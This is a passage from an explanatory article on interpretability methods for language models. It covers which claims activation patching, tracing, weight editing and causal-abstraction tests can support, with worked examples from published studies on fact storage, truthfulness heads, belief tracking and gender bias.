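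| 5. This is why the model behaves as it does | Everything under claim 4, plus evidence that the mechanism accounts for most of the behaviour on ordinary prompts and that rival explanations fail |

The second claim can be true of a set when the third is not. The IOI name movers are an example, because they depend on earlier heads for the information about which name to avoid.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

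Joshi and colleagues sort such claims with a scheme from Pearl, who distinguished three levels of causal question. Evidence from one level can't by itself support a claim at a higher one. Their main example is refusal, where a model declines to answer a harmful request. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this.)

| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
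| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | We can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Replacing them changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change in the activations would have led to refusal? | This change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change works on other prompts |

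Patching belongs to the second level. It measures an average effect over a set of prompts, which covers the first of the five claims and, when patching is run in both directions, much of the second. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the third level because it concerns what the model would have done on a particular prompt without the selected components. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

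That seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, because an experimenter can ablate the set, rerun the model on the same prompt and observe the result. The difficulty returns when the claim uses human concepts. To find out whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, we need to know which activations amount to recognising harm, and we can't learn that just by rerunning the model.

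Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They compared the level of each claim's method with the level of its wording, and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Some claims, for example, used "encodes" or "the circuit" to describe patching results. The count depends on how one reads such wording, since many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a classifier can recover the information from the activations. Joshi and colleagues accept this and blame unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, so the result doesn't mean that half the claims are false.

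Two of their other examples concern methods close to patching. The first is the sparse autoencoder. Several different sets of features may reconstruct a model's activations about equally well, so a good reconstruction doesn't establish that the features are the model's own concepts. The second is steering, which adds a vector to the activations. If the vector reliably makes a model refuse, the experimenter has found a way to control refusal. To say that the model itself represents refusal along that vector, one would also want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of prompt, affects little else, and combines as expected with the model's other computations.

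### Editing as a test of storage

"Store" is an awkward word for describing patching results because a model computes its activations afresh for every prompt, and only its weights persist. If restoring an activation in layer 15 brings back the right answer, the weights that produced that activation may be in earlier layers.

Editing seems like a natural way to test whether a layer's weights store a fact, because if they do, changing them should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues used their average tracing results to choose which layers to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines whether tracing results for individual facts show which layers are best to edit.

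1. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.
2. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers, after adding noise to the subject. They recorded the largest share of the lost probability that each window recovered at any token.
3. They then edited the fact at nine different layers, one at a time, with ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues. ROME changes one MLP layer's output matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer.
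4. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, $(p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}})/(1 - p_{\text{before}})$. An edit that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.9.
5. Finally, they used regression to see how much of the variation in these scores they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both.

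The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

ROME nearly always worked, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the gap between the last layer and the rest. The result is good evidence that one can rewrite a fact almost anywhere in the network, but weaker evidence that tracing and editing are unrelated.

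The follow-up experiments deal with much of this problem. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five versions of the task:

- making the model give a false answer, as before;
- making it give the answer it had produced on the noised prompt;
- erasing the fact;
- strengthening the fact;
- forcing the right answer on a noised prompt.

On average, the choice of layer now explained only 58.5% of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relation was clearest in the last version, which Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing and which has little practical use. The main finding also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts and other measures of success. All the experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

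### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues themselves give the main defence of tracing. Tracing is used to find where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, which need not be where an edit to the weights would best alter the answer. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They also credit tracing with pointing to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

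If tracing and editing are used to answer different questions, a poor correlation between their results doesn't count against tracing, but a successful edit can't confirm a tracing result either. A researcher who dismisses the 3.2% as irrelevant shouldn't then cite an edit as proof that tracing found where the model stores a fact.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked how much a successful edit proves. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, using questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. An earlier method trained a classifier on each head's activations to separate truthful from untruthful answers, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. It steered the model by adding, at each of these heads, the average difference between the activations for truthful and untruthful answers.

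When Wang and Veitch repeated this, the 16 selected heads produced clearly better answers than random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). This is not conclusive evidence for the location, because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the vectors added to them. The random heads may have done badly only because their vectors were poor.

To make the comparison fair, they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edit changes the residual stream $r$ after an attention layer to

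$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (a \cdot o)\, W b ,$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer before projection, $W$ is the layer's output matrix, and training adjusts the vectors $a$ and $b$. Only the entries of $b$ that belong to the chosen heads may differ from zero. With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices throughout the model, but random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had looked promising to the classifiers.

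The single-head result is a little less extreme than it sounds, because the restriction applies to $b$ but not to $a$. The edit writes through one head, but the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer can determine the edit's strength. Even so, no head stands out as the place to control truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch distinguish a weak sense of "localised", that an edit at the location can change the behaviour, from a strong sense, that the location is unique or at least necessary. Any successful edit demonstrates the weak sense, but monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads requires the strong one. Wang and Veitch see no useful intermediate sense that would apply to a location no better than a random one.

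Their result applies only partly to patching. Training can put information into a head that it never carried before, whereas an ordinary patch inserts an activation that the model computed on another prompt. Patching along a trained direction can also add new information to some extent, as the dormant pathways showed. The best control for a storage claim is therefore to give random locations the same treatment, including any training, and see whether the selected location still does better. Yan and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which editing guided by tracing rivalled fine-tuning. Whether that result is evidence about storage also depends on how well the same edits work at other locations.

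### Testing a named function

The fourth claim requires an algorithm specific enough that a test could show it is wrong. Causal abstraction is a framework for such tests. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and performs the same intervention on the causal model and the network. The algorithm passes if the two outputs agree.

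The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to their sum. Suppose a hidden unit called L3 holds the sum of the first two.

1. On the input [1, 3, 5], the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9.
2. On the input [4, 5, 6], the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15.
3. In the algorithm, replace the first intermediate sum with the second. The output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
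4. In the network, run [1, 3, 5] again with L3's value from [4, 5, 6]. If the hypothesis is right, the output should also be 14.

This is ordinary patching with a definite prediction. We can see why the prediction is useful by working out what we would expect under other hypotheses about L3.

| What L3 contributes | Output with L3 from [4, 5, 6] | Output with L3 from [4, 5, 7] |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 14 | 14 |
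| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 13 |
| First number only | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing | 9 | 9 |

If a study tested only whether patching L3 changes the output, every row but the last would count as a success. The first pair of inputs separates the favoured hypothesis from the rest, but telling the second and third rows apart requires another pair.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. For $n$ pairs of a base input $b_i$ and a source input $s_i$,

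$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N(b_i;\, L \leftarrow L(s_i)) = H(b_i;\, V \leftarrow V(s_i)) \,\big].$$

$N$ is the network, $L$ is the part under test, $H$ is the algorithm, $V$ is the matching variable, and the arrow marks the replacement. The term in brackets is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. A network can solve a task perfectly and still have a low IIA, because it may reach the right answers in some other way.

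Interpreting a high IIA also requires a baseline. Suppose a variable has two values, and the two inputs have the same value in half the pairs. The algorithm predicts no change on those pairs, so if the network solves the task, patching a part that does nothing would give an IIA of 50%.

Even a perfect score may not show that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers. If L3 were a vector instead of a single number, it could hold the two numbers separately, and a later layer could add them. The patched output would still be 14 every time. To rule this out, the researcher would have to look for a part of L3 that changes only one of the two numbers.

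### Maps that fit any algorithm

In a real model, a variable in the algorithm rarely matches a single neuron or head. Researchers therefore often train an alignment map $\phi$, which writes a layer's activation in new coordinates. They exchange some of these coordinates between two runs, then apply the inverse map to convert the result back into an activation. In DAS, the map is linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Their theorem covers every network and every algorithm for a task that meet five conditions:

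- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs give different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Then some map makes the network match the algorithm perfectly, roughly because every activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore determine which two inputs the experimenter has combined and return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

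Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for IOI with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, IIA reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map scored near 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map came close to perfect only once training had finished.

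Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and they describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This caveat is fair for the theorem but applies less to the experiments, which measured IIA on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples. Testing a map on new sentence templates and new names would be more demanding.

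Another reply is to allow only linear maps. The Pythia results partly support this, because the linear map's success tracked the model's progress on the task. But a linear map can only find information that the model represents linearly, and there is evidence that models represent some concepts in other ways. A simple map may therefore miss real structure, while a complex one may produce structure that isn't in the model, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who trained classifiers on activations had the same argument years earlier and never settled it, but they developed useful controls, such as measuring how much a classifier can memorise.

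The most useful control for a learned map is to train the same map on the same network with random weights. If the untrained network also scores near 100%, the score reflects the map rather than what the network learned. This objection doesn't apply directly to patching whole heads or neurons, which involves no trained map, but the problem of non-uniqueness still does.

### From locations to a mechanism

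*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* shows how a study can get from the first claim to the fourth. In it, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

The first experiments used ordinary patching of the residual stream, one token and layer at a time. At the last token, information about the character and the object in the question appeared first, and the word for the drink replaced it in later layers. These results showed where information travelled but not what form it took.

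Prakash and colleagues then wrote down an algorithm in which the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second. At the drink's token, the model stores the IDs of the matching character and object alongside the drink's ID. When the question arrives, the model copies the character and object IDs to the last token, where attention uses them to find the matching drink's ID. It then uses the drink's ID in the same way to retrieve the word for the drink. They call each of these retrievals a lookback, and the copied ID serves as a pointer to the information being retrieved.

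To test an unusual prediction of the algorithm, the experimenters patched the residual stream at the last token from a second story into the original one. In the original story, the question is about Carla, who comes second, and the answer is "coffee". The second story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so Carla comes first and the answer is "tea".

| What the patched activation carries | Predicted answer | Layers where the model gave it |
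|---|---|---|
| A pointer to the first drink | beer | 34–52 |
| The word for the drink | tea | after 56 |

"Beer" is not the answer in either unpatched run. A tracing study that measured only the recovery of "tea" would have found nothing of interest in layers 34 to 52.

"Beer" is also the only other drink in the original story, so a patch that merely stopped the model from finding "coffee" might have the same result. Stories with three or more drinks would help separate the two explanations. Tests of further predictions make simple disruption less likely. Exchanging the characters' and objects' ordering IDs at their source should change the pointers and the copies at the drink tokens together, without changing the answer. If the activations at the drink tokens are frozen during the exchange, the pointers and copies should no longer match, and the model should name the other drink. The model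 did name the other drink in layers 20 to 34, and the effect depended on the freezing.

The researchers also added a sentence saying whether one character could see the other. Patching only that sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked by itself, but both together did. We would expect this if one place holds a pointer and the other holds the address it has to match. Testing only one patch at a time would have missed this joint effect.

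The evidence for the first two lookbacks is good on these stories. It is weaker for the third, which handles visibility, because stories with two characters weren't enough to determine what information the model retrieves. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues also report results for two other models and a second dataset.

The fifth claim would need more evidence. The lookbacks plausibly explain how the model gets the right answer in such stories, but the experiments used only stories it answered correctly, so we don't know whether its mistakes come from the same mechanism. If we could use the algorithm to predict which stories the model gets wrong, and which wrong answer it gives, we would have strong evidence that the lookbacks are why it behaves as it does.

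### Rewriting "store stereotype information"

Yan and colleagues write that a positive score on their bias metric indicates that the patched components "store stereotype information". For the heads they selected in GPT-2 medium, the experiment supports a narrower statement:

> In GPT-2 medium, we replaced the attention weights of up to 76 of the 384 heads with the values they take when "he" replaces "she" in the prompt. Over 44 WinoGender prompts, this raised the ratio of the anti-stereotyped continuation's average token probability to the stereotyped continuation's by a mean of 21.8%. The best of 1,000 random sets of the same size raised it by 15.3%. We selected and scored the heads on the same prompts.

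This is the first of the five claims. "Store" is a poor word for it because attention weights, despite their name, are activations. They determine where a head gets information from, so a patch may change the output by redirecting a head to information that another component supplied.

"Stereotype" is also doubtful. In the prompt "The technician told the customer that she", changing "she" to "he" makes the model more likely to continue with the completed repair. A head that only passes on the pronoun's gender would score above zero if another part of the model, perhaps an MLP layer, associates technicians with men. The score can't distinguish that head from one that contributes the association itself.

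The following experiments would support stronger wording.

| Stronger claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The effect extends beyond these 44 prompts | Patch the same heads on new sentences with other occupations |
| The heads are sufficient for the effect of changing the pronoun | Compare the effect of patching the set with that of patching all heads |
| The heads are necessary for it | Change the pronoun in the prompt but keep the selected heads' attention weights at their original values |
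| The heads respond to stereotypes and not just to pronouns | Repeat the patch on sentences such as "The king told the queen that she", where the meaning of the words fixes the gender |
| The heads' parameters store the association | Train the best possible edit at these heads and at random heads, and compare how far each removes the bias without harming the model's handling of pronouns |
| The heads compute a named function | State an algorithm for linking pronouns to occupations, and measure IIA on new sentences and in an untrained copy of the model |
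| The heads are why the model is biased | Predict from their activity which new sentences will show bias, then ablate them and see whether the bias disappears while other abilities remain |

The sentences about kings and queens are a sensible place to start, because testing them takes only new prompts and a few more patched runs. If the heads have just as large an effect on those sentences, the word "stereotype" should also be dropped.
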